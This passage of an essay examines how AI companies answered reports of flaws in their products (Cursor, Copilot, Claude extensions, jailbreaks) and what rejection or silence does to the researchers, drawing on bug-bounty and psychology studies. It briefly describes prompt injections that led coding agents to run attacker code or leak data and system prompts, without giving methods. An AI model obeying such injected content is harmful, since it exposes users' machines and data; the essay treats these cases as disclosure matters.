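Some companies agree that an attack works but regard preventing it as the user's job. In December 2025 the AI security company Mindgard reported a flaw in the AI coding tool Cursor through HackerOne. If a developer opened a folder of code that contained a malicious program, Cursor could run the program without asking. This is a conventional software flaw that doesn't need prompt injection. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* states that HackerOne reproduced and confirmed the flaw.

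More than six months later, after nearly 200 new releases of Cursor, the flaw was still there. In July 2026 Mindgard published the details so that users could protect themselves. Cursor explained itself only afterward, in a response to the news site Dark Reading. Cursor said the report fell outside its bug bounty and its definition of a security issue because customers are responsible for judging the code they open. It recommended a setting called Workspace Trust for people who handle unfamiliar code, and acknowledged that it should have told Mindgard of its decision.

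Mindgard replied that makers of similar tools had repeatedly treated this kind of flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it. It added that Workspace Trust is off by default, and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people buy Cursor for. These are good arguments, since users can only take responsibility for risks the software lets them see. Mindgard sells AI security services and gains from the publicity, but Cursor's admission that it had reached a decision without telling Mindgard supports the most important part of the complaint. Had Mindgard been told, it could have contested the decision months earlier. Mindgard called the eventual explanation "unsatisfying" but welcomed the admission.

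The security company Tenable met a similar argument over GitHub Copilot Chat, another coding assistant, after struggling to deliver its report. It first asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025. GitHub replied that reports had to go through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August Tenable found that the project's security file pointed to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, and submitted the finding there. Microsoft opened a case the same day. According to the timeline in Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Tenable had to log in and ask for news in September. The vendor argued that the problem was not a security issue because Workspace Trust should deal with it.

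Anthropic took a similar view of a flaw that LayerX, another security company, found in Claude's desktop extensions. A calendar entry could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum CVSS severity score. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic declined to act because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", which is the company's description of the attacks it intends to defend against. The severity score did not settle the matter because the two companies disagreed about who should prevent the attack.

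Companies don't routinely refuse prompt injection reports. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, Anthropic had issued several patches while still working with the researchers, and the flaw had received a CVE number. Microsoft accepted a report from the data security company Varonis on 31 August 2025 about theft of personal information through Copilot, and released a fix on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber.

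### A refusal that looks justified

Microsoft also rejected four Copilot findings from John Russell, a security engineer, ruling them all out of scope. In this case, the company has the better argument. Two of the findings were prompt injections that exposed Copilot's system prompt. Another bypassed the limits on which file types users can upload, and the last let a user run commands inside the isolated environment that Copilot uses for code. The dispute became public in January 2026.

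Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) relayed in Japanese a Microsoft statement that BleepingComputer had obtained. Microsoft thanked researchers for their reports and said it had applied its published criteria. It said a report may be out of scope if the attack crosses no security boundary, affects only the attacker's own environment, or reveals only information that needs little protection.

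According to TecnetOne, Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude rejects the same inputs, so Microsoft could validate them better. That is a fair reason to improve the product, but it doesn't show that an attacker could hurt anyone. People who get a forbidden type of file into their own session gain no access to anyone else's data, and running a command inside an isolated environment is much less serious than escaping from it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, considers exposure of a system prompt a vulnerability only if the prompt contains secrets or the product relies on it for protection.

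The refusal is hardest to defend for injections hidden in someone else's document, because the attacker and the victim are then different people. If Russell had shown that such a document could be used to steal a user's data, his report would have resembled the one from Varonis, which Microsoft accepted. His reported objections are technical, and neither article quotes him on how he felt about the refusal.

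### The cases side by side

The table covers the eight reports with the fullest records.

| Report | What came back | Company's account | Outcome | Reporter's stated reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuszmar to OpenAI, late 2024: jailbreak | Referral to Bugcrowd; contact only through CERT/CC | Thanked him; no explanation of the delay | Partial mitigation by January 2025, public credit | Horror, physical pain, an overwhelming urge to be heard |
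| Fire and colleagues to several developers, 2025: universal jailbreak | Silence from several, "out of scope" from others | Outside bounty scope | Published in May 2025 | "Underwhelming" |
| Rehberger to Anthropic, May 2025: data theft through Claude Code | High severity grade | Accepted | Fixed in 11 days | Thanks |
| Schoene and Canca to four developers, 2025: self-harm safeguards | Automated acknowledgements | None to the researchers | Most models better by 2026, cause unknown | Alarm at the chatbots; nothing quoted on the silence |
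| Barton-Cooper to xAI, October 2025: universal jailbreak | Automated reply | None quoted | Unknown | Criticism of the channels |
| Rehberger to Anthropic, October 2025: data theft through Claude | Closed in an hour, reversed within five days | "Process hiccup" | Still unfixed in January 2026, according to PromptArmor | Disagreement |
| Mindgard to Cursor, December 2025: unwanted code execution | No decision for over six months | Customers' responsibility; should have told Mindgard | Published while unpatched | "Unsatisfying" |
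| Russell to Microsoft, public in January 2026: four Copilot issues | Out of scope | No security boundary crossed | Microsoft stood by its refusal | Technical objections |

Companies often gave a proper answer after publicity or the involvement of an intermediary. Anthropic reversed its decision after Rehberger's post, Cursor gave its reasons after Mindgard published, and OpenAI responded to Kuszmar's finding once CERT/CC was involved. These cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because researchers who get a good answer in private have less reason to complain, but researchers could still reasonably conclude from them that going public works better than waiting.

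### Why the cases cannot show how often this happens

Outsiders know about most of these reports because the reporter went public, and people with a grievance have more reason to do so. As a made-up example, suppose companies receive 1,000 reports and mishandle 100. If half of those 100 reporters publish a complaint, and 2% of the other 900 write about a good experience, the public sees 50 bad cases and 18 good ones. Nearly three quarters of the visible cases are bad, although the companies mishandled only one report in ten. Mishandling would look more common than it is whenever unhappy reporters are more likely to publish than satisfied ones.

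Companies also leave gaps in the public record when they keep successful reports quiet. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers who reported flaws in AI agents but did not announce the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. A report that earned payment and thanks may therefore be no more visible to the public than one the researcher gave up on.

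Other bad experiences stay hidden too. According to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Shayne Longpre, who led the work on FLARE-AI, has said that some researchers keep flaws secret because they fear a ban or prosecution. People who signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to describe a refusal. Somebody who sent a single email, heard nothing and lost interest has probably never written about it. Rejection and silence could therefore be more or less common than these cases suggest.

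Some complaints are also difficult to check. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek article from December, relays a researcher's claim that Anthropic does not answer emails about its mistakes. In July, the researcher and people from CERT/CC's parent institute had described several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. If true, this would be a recent example of a company not responding to a report with institutional support, but it rests on one researcher's word.

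In August 2025, Rehberger published a series of posts on flaws in many companies' AI products, noting how each company had responded. Because the series includes flaws that companies fixed, it gives a fairer picture than reports of unfixed flaws alone. Willison wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had failed to fix an "alarming number" of the flaws within 90 or 120 days. The series makes it hard to dismiss unrepaired flaws as a few exceptions. Still, Rehberger chose which products to test and which findings to write up, and a missing fix doesn't necessarily mean that the company ignored him.

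The same problem affects what is known about reporters' feelings. Most of the people in these cases are security professionals or academics who can publish through a company blog, a university press office or a journal. Refusals are part of their work, and they have reasons to sound composed when they write about them. Kuszmar's distress is on record because a journalist interviewed him about it. His distress may be unusual, but the others wrote mostly about the flaws and the companies, and said little about what the experience was like for them.

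## What rejection and silence do to the person who reported

Nobody appears to have studied the mental health of people who report AI flaws. The closest evidence comes from software security, where researchers have asked bug hunters what they find hardest, and two network researchers have written about their own stressful disclosure. Psychologists have also studied people who were ignored, refused without explanation or let down. Their work suggests how a company's response could harm a reporter, but they studied students, nurses and soldiers, so applying their findings to people who report AI flaws is an inference.

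### What bug hunters find hardest

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) describes three linked studies of people who report software flaws for rewards. The researchers first asked 56 hunters to list everything that influenced their work, including its benefits and challenges, and condensed the answers into 54 factors. Another 159 hunters then rated each factor's importance to them on a seven-point scale. The researchers then interviewed 24 hunters about the reasons behind the ratings.

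The table shows seven of the 16 challenges.

| Challenge | What the term covered | Listed by, out of 56 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor responsiveness | Slow replies or none | 30 | 0.130 |
| Dissatisfaction with responses | Lower rewards than expected, for example after a severity downgrade | 26 | 0.120 |
| Unclear scope | Vague rules about what the programme accepts | 3 | 0.082 |
| Duplicates | Too many reports marked as already known | 4 | 0.078 |
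| Stress and uncertainty | Fear of burnout, isolation, irregular income | 5 | 0.062 |
| Difficulty working with managers | Disrespect or demands for extra work | 23 | 0.044 |
| Legal threats | Fear of civil or criminal action | 2 | 0.028 |

A weight is neither a percentage of hunters nor a measure of distress. The researchers did not average the ratings, because the gap between "moderately" and "very" challenging may not be the same size as the gap between "very" and "extremely". They looked only at which of two factors a hunter rated higher. From those comparisons they estimated weights such that

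chance that factor A outranks factor B = weight of A ÷ (weight of A + weight of B).

Poor responsiveness has a weight of 0.130 and stress and uncertainty has 0.062, so poor responsiveness accounts for about 68% of their combined weight. The same calculation gives it 82% against legal threats but only 52% against dissatisfaction with responses, so the top two challenges are nearly level. The weights of all 16 challenges add up to 1, for an average of 0.0625, which means that stress and uncertainty, in eighth place, is about average.

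The ranking doesn't show whether silence causes hunters stress or only annoys them. The stress item was mostly about the insecurity of freelance work, and a hunter who lost sleep over an unanswered report could reasonably have counted that as poor responsiveness. "Dissatisfaction with responses" mainly covers disappointing rewards, so its weight doesn't show how hard hunters find an outright refusal. The survey does show that hunters consider communication with companies the most difficult part of their work, ahead of finding flaws in well-protected systems.

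In the interviews, five hunters described programmes that had completely ignored attempts to communicate. One complained of managers who closed valid reports as "not applicable, with no reason" and then ignored his follow-up comments. Four hunters wanted frequent updates when a payment was late, and one said such delays were acceptable as long as the updates came.

Sixteen of the 24 bug hunters had disagreed with a company's evaluation of a bug, usually over whether it counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Eight thought managers had misunderstood reports. Five believed that companies might trick hunters to avoid paying. One said that a programme would ask for more information, fix the bug, lower its severity and then stop replying. The study couldn't check these accusations, but when a company rejects a report without giving reasons, the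 hunter can't easily tell an honest mistake from cheating. Four hunters said that when a company marked their report as a duplicate, seeing the original reassured them that the managers weren't lying.

Bug bounty hunters rarely mentioned their mental health directly, and when they did, they were usually talking about money. One found it "kind of depressing" to go for days or weeks without finding a bug. Another had a full-time job and thought that relying on bounties instead "might have impacted my mental health". Someone who reports a jailbreak through an unpaid form doesn't have this worry about income, but they also get no payment to show that anyone valued the work, so a reply may matter more to them.

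Some hunters were content, and one described a "really positive experience" for the most part. Nine interviewees thought hunters were partly to blame for communication problems, for example because they wrote unclear reports.

All 159 respondents had stayed in bug hunting long enough to take part in the survey. Most probably came from a group of 586 hunters whom the researchers contacted because they had a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020, which means they had had at least some success. Somebody who sent two reports, heard nothing and gave up would not have been in that group. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge this survivor bias, which probably makes the survey a poor guide to the people who took rejection or silence worst. The sample was also overwhelmingly male and mostly under 30.

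### A disclosure that took eight months

Giovane Moura and John Heidemann describe the emotional side of waiting in more detail. In 2020 they and their colleagues came across a flaw in the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. If two domains each pointed to the other for their address, some software kept sending queries indefinitely. The extra queries had already raised traffic to New Zealand's .nz servers by 50%. An attacker could have used the flaw to overload the servers behind a whole country's websites.

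None of the researchers had disclosed a new vulnerability before. On 1 September 2020 they emailed people they knew at Google, whose public lookup service had sent 99% of the looping queries in their data. Their contacts acknowledged the problem and said they would look into it. Nearly three months later, the flaw was still there, so the researchers reported it again through Google's official channel. They then told Google that they would present the flaw to a closed meeting of network operators on 5 February 2021. Google fixed its service the day before the meeting. The researchers spent the next three months warning more operators and published the flaw on 6 May, just over eight months after their first email.

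Moura and Heidemann write in *Vulnerability Disclosure Considered Stressful* (2023) that while they waited, they were "deeply concerned" that attackers would find the flaw and use it against other operators. They felt that this could have made them complicit. That is a heavy worry for people who found the flaw by accident and reported it voluntarily. It would also be hard to reassure them completely, because keeping quiet left the operators unprepared and publishing early could have helped the attackers.

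Google's bug tracker sent the researchers updates at every stage, but never gave a date for the fix. The flaw's priority grade only meant that Google should deal with it on a "reasonable timescale". The case therefore gives limited support to the bug hunters' view that updates make a delay bearable. Updates can show that someone is working on a problem, but a researcher who fears an attack also needs to know when it will be fixed.

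Publication brought a different kind of stress, as one operator accused the researchers of fear-mongering and another commented sarcastically that the problem was already known. Google's staff and other software developers were mostly appreciative. Writing guides for operators and giving talks in four languages was also tiring. Moura and Heidemann call disclosure emotionally taxing overall, so some of the strain would have remained even if Google had fixed its service in a week.

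An operator in the Americas also told the researchers that similar traffic surges had hit its servers several times. According to APNIC's *Vulnerability disclosure* (2023), Moura's shorter account of the case, the operator had privately told its contacts at Google, but the problem continued for years and caused frustration. Moura could not verify this. If it is true, the people who had waited longest never published anything about the problem, and their frustration is on record only because someone else wrote about it.

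Sri Ramulu, Rotthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Poster: Computer Security Researchers' Experiences with Vulnerability Disclosures*, note that researchers may struggle to find out whom a flaw affects and how to contact them, and that companies may ignore them or respond with hostility. The abstract does not give figures for how often this happens or how much distress it causes. According to *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), finding contact details is even harder when a researcher has to warn many affected organisations. A researcher can therefore do a lot of tedious work before any company receives the report.

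### Silence as ostracism

Psychologists call ignoring and excluding someone *ostracism*. Kipling Williams, who developed the best-known theory of it, argues that ostracism threatens four needs: to belong, to think well of oneself, to have some control over events and to feel that one's existence matters to others. Someone who gets no response lacks even the acknowledgment that comes with an argument, and has no objections to answer.

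Williams, Cheung and Choi (2000) tested the theory in *Cyberostracism*, an online experiment with 1,486 people from 62 countries. Each participant played virtual catch with what seemed to be two other people, but a computer controlled both. The more participants were left out, the worse they felt and the less they felt that they belonged or had any control, even though the game had no prize and they would never meet the other players. In a later study, *How Low Can You Go?* (Zadro, Williams and Richardson, 2004), participants who were left out felt about as bad whether they believed they were playing with people or a computer.

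These results suggest that a company's silence could hurt even if the reporter knows that nobody intended a slight, and that realising only an automatic mail system has answered may not be much comfort. Control is probably the need most relevant to a reporter. Kuszmar's overwhelming urge to be heard is what one might expect from someone who has lost all influence over an urgent problem, although his fear of the jailbreak itself probably contributed to it.

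Reporting differs from the experiments in ways that could make silence more or less painful. A game of catch lasts a few minutes, while a report may represent weeks of work and go unanswered for months. But a player can see the others throwing the ball to each other, whereas a reporter can suppose that the email went to spam or that an engineer is already working on a fix, which may protect them for a while. A researcher with supportive colleagues also has other places to belong.

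### Refusals without reasons

People care how someone reached a decision as well as whether it went their way. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker developed this idea in *Procedural Justice* (1975), which dealt mainly with legal disputes and emphasised whether people could present their case. Later researchers added that people want respectful treatment and an honest explanation, which they called interactional justice.

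Jerald Greenberg's *Losing Sleep Over Organizational Injustice* (2006) measured insomnia among 467 nurses at four hospitals, two of which had changed their pay policy in a way that reduced nurses' pay. At one of these two hospitals, and at one where pay had stayed the same, supervisors received training in how to treat staff fairly, including how to explain decisions. Nurses whose pay had fallen reported more insomnia than the others. Among them, those whose supervisors had received the training reported less, and the difference was still there six months later. With only four hospitals, other differences between them could have influenced the result, but it suggests that fair treatment can reduce the strain of a bad outcome without changing the outcome.

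For AI reports, this implies that two rejections of the same finding could affect the reporter very differently. DeepSeek gave reasons when it answered Kuszmar's second report, so he had a specific claim to dispute, while Rehberger had to argue about whether his October report to Anthropic was in scope at all. Neither man has said publicly that one kind of answer was easier to accept, so these cases only illustrate the theory.

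Explanations also have limits. A researcher who is sure that a jailbreak could help somebody build a weapon may find a detailed but wrong explanation more infuriating than a brief one, because the detail shows that the company understood the report and still did nothing. Mindgard welcomed Cursor's admission that it had communicated poorly, but still disagreed with Cursor after hearing its reasons. Mindgard thus judged Cursor's handling of the report separately from its decision, as Thibaut and Walker's theory would predict.

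Disputes over reports can also become personal. CyberScoop quotes Katie Moussouris, who used to run Microsoft's outreach to security researchers, on a public argument between Microsoft and a researcher. She thought both sides presented it as a dispute about coordinated disclosure, but that the underlying grievance was "personal and specific" and Microsoft had become emotional. This is her interpretation, not the researcher's, but she has been on the company's side of such arguments and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly Microsoft behaved.

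### Trust in the company

Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd use the term *institutional betrayal* for harm that an institution does to people who trust or depend on it, including by failing to prevent wrongdoing or to respond properly when someone reports it. In *Dangerous Safe Havens* (2013), they surveyed 345 women at a university, 233 of whom said they had had an unwanted sexual experience. The survey also asked about the institution's conduct, for example whether it had made the experience more likely or made it difficult to report. Women who said an institution had failed them in these ways had more anxiety and dissociation (a feeling of being detached from oneself or one's surroundings) than women who had an unwanted experience but described no such failure.

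The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't prove that the institutions' conduct caused the extra symptoms. Women who were already more distressed may have judged the institution more harshly. A rejected bug report is also not comparable to a sexual assault. The theory is useful here for its idea that an organisation's poor response does additional harm when the person had good reason to rely on that organisation.

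Many external researchers have no such relationship with an AI company. They may expect very little from it, and an academic who tests eight chatbots does not depend on any of the eight developers. The theory fits better when a researcher believed a company's published promise to respond, or earns much of their income from its bounties. It may also apply to people who admire a company for its commitment to safety. They could plausibly feel more let down by its silence than by silence from a company they never trusted, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they do.

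### Knowing about a danger and being unable to fix it

Moura and Heidemann's fear of complicity is different from feeling ignored. It resembles what the philosopher Andrew Jameton called *moral distress* in *Nursing Practice* (1984), which nurses feel when they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it almost impossible. A person who reports a dangerous flaw may be in much the same position, because they know somebody should repair it but only the company can.

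*Moral injury* is a related but more lasting kind of harm. *Moral Injury and Moral Repair in War Veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) describes it as the consequence of doing, failing to prevent or witnessing things that violate one's deeply held moral beliefs. Nash, Marino Carper and colleagues (2013) developed a nine-item questionnaire, the Moral Injury Events Scale, to measure exposure to such events among US Marines. The answers fell into two groups, one about moral violations by oneself or others, including failures to act, and one about betrayal by people one had trusted. A reporter who stays quiet while a company delays could recognise both in their own experience.

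*The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare* (Nanthakumaran, Orjiakor and Balabanova, 2026), based on a review of 25 publications and interviews with four experts, links corruption to stress, anxiety, depressive symptoms and moral injury among patients, health workers and people who fight corruption. Robust reporting systems seemed to protect people in some circumstances. The studies varied widely and the reviewers did not formally assess their quality, so the review is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. Corruption also involves people who knowingly do wrong, while a company that ignores a jailbreak report may just be disorganised.

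Moral distress should depend mainly on the flaw, not on how politely the company replies. If the flaw is dangerous and still works, a courteous reply will not remove the reason for distress, as Moura and Heidemann found while Google kept them updated. If the company quietly fixes it, the reporter may feel relieved after repeating the test, even though nobody has written back. A refusal could also help if it convincingly explains why the flaw is less dangerous than the reporter thought. Someone who gets a story app to print a mild swear word has little reason for moral distress, though they may still dislike being ignored.

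Moral distress is especially relevant to reports of AI failures involving weapons or self-harm. It may also be difficult to resolve, because a model's answers vary and one failed attempt to reproduce the problem does not show that the company has fixed it. The reporter may also know that other people could find the same jailbreak, but have no way to tell whether anyone has used it to cause harm.

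### Whether silence hurts more than refusal

Of these explanations, only ostracism clearly implies that silence should hurt more than refusal, because a company that refuses a report has at least acknowledged that the reporter exists. The answer is less clear for procedural justice, since a one-word closure gives no more reasons than silence does. For institutional betrayal, it depends on what the company had led the reporter to expect, and for moral distress, it depends mainly on whether the flaw is still dangerous.

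No study appears to compare the effects of rejection and silence on people who report AI or software flaws. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, poor responsiveness had a slightly higher weight than dissatisfaction with responses, but the first item included slow replies and the second was mostly about rewards. The 52% chance of poor responsiveness outranking dissatisfaction would be weak evidence even if the items had matched silence and rejection exactly.

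In laboratory research published as *When Silence Is Not Golden*, Rudert, Hales and colleagues (2017) found that being excluded threatened people's psychological needs less when the people excluding them acknowledged them. Williams was one of the researchers, and the result supports his theory. If it applies to reporting, even a brief refusal from a person should usually be easier to bear than no reply. But the participants had not found anything dangerous, and nobody told them their work was worthless, as a dismissive answer to a report might seem to do.

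Experiments suggest that rejection and silence may cause different kinds of distress, which a single distress score could miss. In *Motivations for Prevention or Promotion Following Social Exclusion* (2009), Molden, Lucas and colleagues had people recall or experience being either explicitly rejected or ignored. Those who were rejected tended to feel agitated and think about things they should not have done, while those who were ignored felt more dejected and thought about things they should have done. A reporter whose finding was rejected might therefore regret sending it, while one who heard nothing might wonder whether a clearer title or a different address would have worked.

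The evidence therefore suggests that silence is often worse than a civil refusal, though how much worse is unknown and this isn't true for everyone. An experienced researcher who expects half of their emails to go unanswered may be more bothered by an unfair refusal from a company that usually behaves well.

### Why whistleblower figures transfer poorly

The most alarming figures on the health of people who report wrongdoing come from employees. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2019) used standard mental health questionnaires to compare 27 Dutch whistleblowers with other groups. About 85% of the whistleblowers had severe or very severe symptoms of at least one problem, such as anxiety, depression, distrust of other people or poor sleep. About 48% had symptoms at clinical levels, high enough that a professional would normally consider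 treatment. These problems were much more common among them than in the general population.

Those percentages correspond to about 23 and 13 of the 27 participants. Even with a random sample of 27 Dutch whistleblowers, the true share with clinical-level symptoms could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 66%. But the participants chose to take part, and those with the worst experiences may have been more willing to do so, or easier to find through support groups. The most unwell may also have felt unable to answer questionnaires. The study did not measure anyone's health before they reported, so some of the problems may have started earlier.

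The bigger difficulty with comparing people who report AI safety failures to whistleblowers is that whistleblowers risk more. An employee who accuses their employer can lose their salary, colleagues and professional reputation, and may spend years in legal disputes. Any of these can cause anxiety or depression on its own. Most people who email an AI company about a jailbreak keep their jobs, and they can talk to friends and colleagues about the experience unless they have agreed to keep the finding secret.

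Both groups have warned an organisation that then failed to act. But the Dutch study can't separate the effect of that failure from the effects of retaliation and lost income, so neither 48% nor any fraction of it can serve as an estimate for AI reporters. Its figures are more relevant to AI company employees who report a flaw internally and are punished for it. External researchers who face legal threats or account bans fall in between, because they also risk punishment but usually don't depend on the company for their wages.

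### The strain of reading harmful output

People who test AI systems can also become distressed by what the systems produce. Somebody checking for self-harm failures may have to read detailed descriptions of methods, and somebody testing for abusive content may spend hours asking for it in different ways. This happens before they send a report, and a prompt and grateful reply does not undo it. Schoene and Canca, for example, wrote that they were shocked by the chatbots' answers on suicide, not by the companies' silence.

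Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that testing AI models has its own psychological demands. Content moderators mostly judge material that other people have made, but a tester has to think like someone with bad intentions and get the model to produce harmful material, often by playing a role over a long conversation. The researchers compare this with the work of actors, therapists and conflict photographers, and call testers' unmet mental health needs a workplace safety problem. That description fits staff and contractors, who have an employer or client to provide support. An external researcher working alone at home may read the same material with nobody there to notice that they need a break.

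Researchers have often left this kind of risk out of their published work. In *SoK*, Bellini, Tseng and colleagues (2023) examined 196 papers on the digital safety of people at high risk of attack, such as activists and survivors of domestic abuse. They note that such studies can harm researchers as well as participants. Most of the papers gave too little detail to judge how safe the procedures were. Readers cannot assume that a researcher coped well just because a paper does not mention distress.

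The strain of reading harmful output and the strain of being ignored can also add to each other. If a company does not say whether it has fixed a flaw, the reporter may repeat the test every few weeks and read the harmful answers again each time. If a study only asked reporters how distressed they were, some of the distress caused by the output would then seem to come from the silence. Researchers could help separate the two by comparing people who reported equally disturbing output but received different responses, and by including people who reported leaks of harmless test data and read nothing upsetting.

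## How a bad experience changes the decision to report again

Someone who keeps testing AI systems will probably find another flaw, and by then they will know how the company treated their last report. Nobody appears to have followed people who report AI flaws from one finding to the next, so most of the evidence again comes from software researchers and employees.

### The options for the next flaw

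Moussouris, formerly of Microsoft, told CyberScoop that researchers can report bugs, withhold them, sell them or publish them, as long as they don't use them to attack or extort anyone. People who find AI safety failures can also take them to a coordinator, a regulator or a journalist. Who is put at risk depends on which option they choose.

| Choice | Risk to the reporter | Risk to everyone else |
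|---|---|---|
| Report to the company again | Wasted effort, another refusal, perhaps an account ban | The flaw stays open if the company does nothing |
| Withhold | Little, apart from a bad conscience | The flaw stays open and somebody else may find it |
| Publish at once | Legal threats, public criticism, no bounty | Attackers can use the flaw until the company fixes it |
| Sell | Prosecution, depending on the buyer and the use | The buyer may use the flaw, and the company has no warning |
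| Go to a coordinator, regulator or journalist | More work, and possibly no answer from them either | As with a private report, plus some risk of a leak |

Publishing a jailbreak can be riskier than publishing a software flaw. Users of a code editor can sometimes protect themselves from a published flaw by changing a setting, but the potential victims of a jailbreak that helps with weapons can't protect themselves this way. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers still publish their findings on X. A reporter can reduce the danger by announcing a flaw without revealing the method, as Rehberger did when Anthropic closed his report.

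Barton-Cooper and Gleave also relay a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it. They give no example of a disappointed reporter who sold one. A malicious researcher may never have intended to report anything, so it isn't clear that better treatment would prevent such sales.

Third parties do not always help, as Kuszmar found when he contacted the FBI and other agencies.

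### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how refusals could lead a person to stop reporting. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a fix is worth 10 points to the reporter. Writing the report costs 2 points and the legal risk costs 1, whatever the company does. A bad refusal costs another 3, and silence counts as a refusal. If p is the chance, in the reporter's estimate, that the company will listen and fix the flaw, then

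value of reporting = 10p − 3(1 − p) − 2 − 1 = 13p − 6.

Withholding is worth 0, so the person reports if p is above 6/13, or about 46%.

The reporter revises p after each answer. Suppose they start as if they had already seen two reports succeed and two fail, which statisticians write as Beta(2,2). Then p is 0.5 and reporting is worth 0.5 points, so they go ahead. They report a jailbreak to three developers at the same time, and all three reject the report. The count is now two successes out of seven, so p falls to 2/7, and they keep the next flaw to themselves because reporting it is worth about −2.3 points.

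Companies could reduce the harm to reporters. A reporter might lose 1 point instead of 3 if the company refuses politely and gives reasons, and a reliable promise not to sue or ban them might remove the legal risk. The table shows the value of the next report under each change.

| Refusals so far | p | No change | Refusal costs 1 | No legal risk | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
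| 1 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −1.67 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.29 | −2.29 | −0.86 | −1.29 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −2.75 | −1.25 | −1.75 | −0.25 |

With these numbers, a single refusal stops the person from reporting, but either change would lead them to report again. After three refusals, it takes both changes, and they are barely enough (11p − 3 is about 0.14). After four, even both together are not enough. Better treatment would therefore help most if it reached people before they had several bad experiences.

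A person who stops reporting also stops learning how the company treats reports. After three refusals, this reporter would need to see three successes to become willing to report again, and they can't get any from reports they don't send. Jerker Denrell and James March called this problem the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). A company could improve its handling of reports considerably without its former reporters noticing, unless they hear about it from someone else.

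Newcomers should give up more easily than veterans, even if both start out equally hopeful. A researcher who starts as if they had seen 20 successes and 20 failures has the same p of 0.5, but three refusals only reduce it to 20/43, or about 0.47, so they would still report, though only just.

The example leaves out several things that affect real people's decisions. Someone with a sense of duty may feel bad about withholding a dangerous jailbreak. If that feeling lowers the score for keeping quiet to −3, they will still report after three refusals, because reporting scores −2.3. Habit can also keep people reporting, since a professional who always reports flaws may not weigh up each decision. Anger can make publishing the flaw attractive as a way to embarrass the company. The example also has no reward for credit or respect, and it compares reporting only with keeping quiet. If publishing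 were worth 1 point, the reporter would have published from the start.

### What researchers and employees say

Research on employees supports the assumption that people report more when they expect to be heard. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of what makes people willing to report wrongdoing and found eight groups of factors. One was the expected outcome, and people were more willing to report if they thought the organisation would act. Moral obligation and anger were also factors, which is a good reason to doubt any calculation that omits them.

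The review covers intentions to report, and saying one would report something is much easier than doing it. In 117 of the studies, participants responded to a hypothetical case, and only 30 dealt with past events. Employees also tend to have more to lose than external researchers, so they may need to be more confident of a result before they speak up.

In 2016 a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey of about 400 software researchers. It found that 92% generally coordinated with the company in some form. Those who had taken another route, such as publishing, had mostly done so because the company didn't meet their expectations, usually about communication. While 70% expected regular updates, only 15% expected a bounty. The survey also found that 60% gave legal threats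 as a reason they might not work with a company.

HackerOne's *2018 Hacker Report* found that nearly one in four hackers had not reported a vulnerability because the company had no channel for it. HackerOne sells such channels, and Akgul and colleagues note that the bounty platforms' surveys seem to be marketing and that nobody has independently verified them. The finding is also weak evidence of how people respond to a refusal, since these companies had no reporting channel. Both surveys predate the widespread use of chatbots, and researchers who hid their findings may not have wanted to answer questions about it.

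The study by Akgul and colleagues has more direct evidence about bad experiences. They asked hunters why they left bounty programmes and, separately, what they found challenging, then merged the two lists because the answers overlapped so much. Some hunters also held back bugs to avoid disputes about scope. Leaving one programme doesn't necessarily mean a hunter stops reporting, because they can move to another, but someone with a jailbreak for one company's model has fewer alternatives.

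The closest evidence for AI is a set of complaints about OpenAI's private biology bounty for its model GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the reactions on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were largely critical. Users objected that the non-disclosure agreement silences participants, that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission, and that people outside the programme have no responsible way to report. One user was interested in the work but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

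Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that capable testers may already be opting out. That is plausible, but comments on a website can't show how many people would otherwise have applied, or whether they were good at finding jailbreaks. The commenters were also reacting to the terms, and may not have had a bad experience of their own. In the worked example, they would be people for whom the burden of reporting is too great from the start. But those who complained about having no recourse were anticipating a refusal, which suggests that the prospect of an unfair decision can put people off before they ever send a report.

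### Ammar Askar's decision to publish

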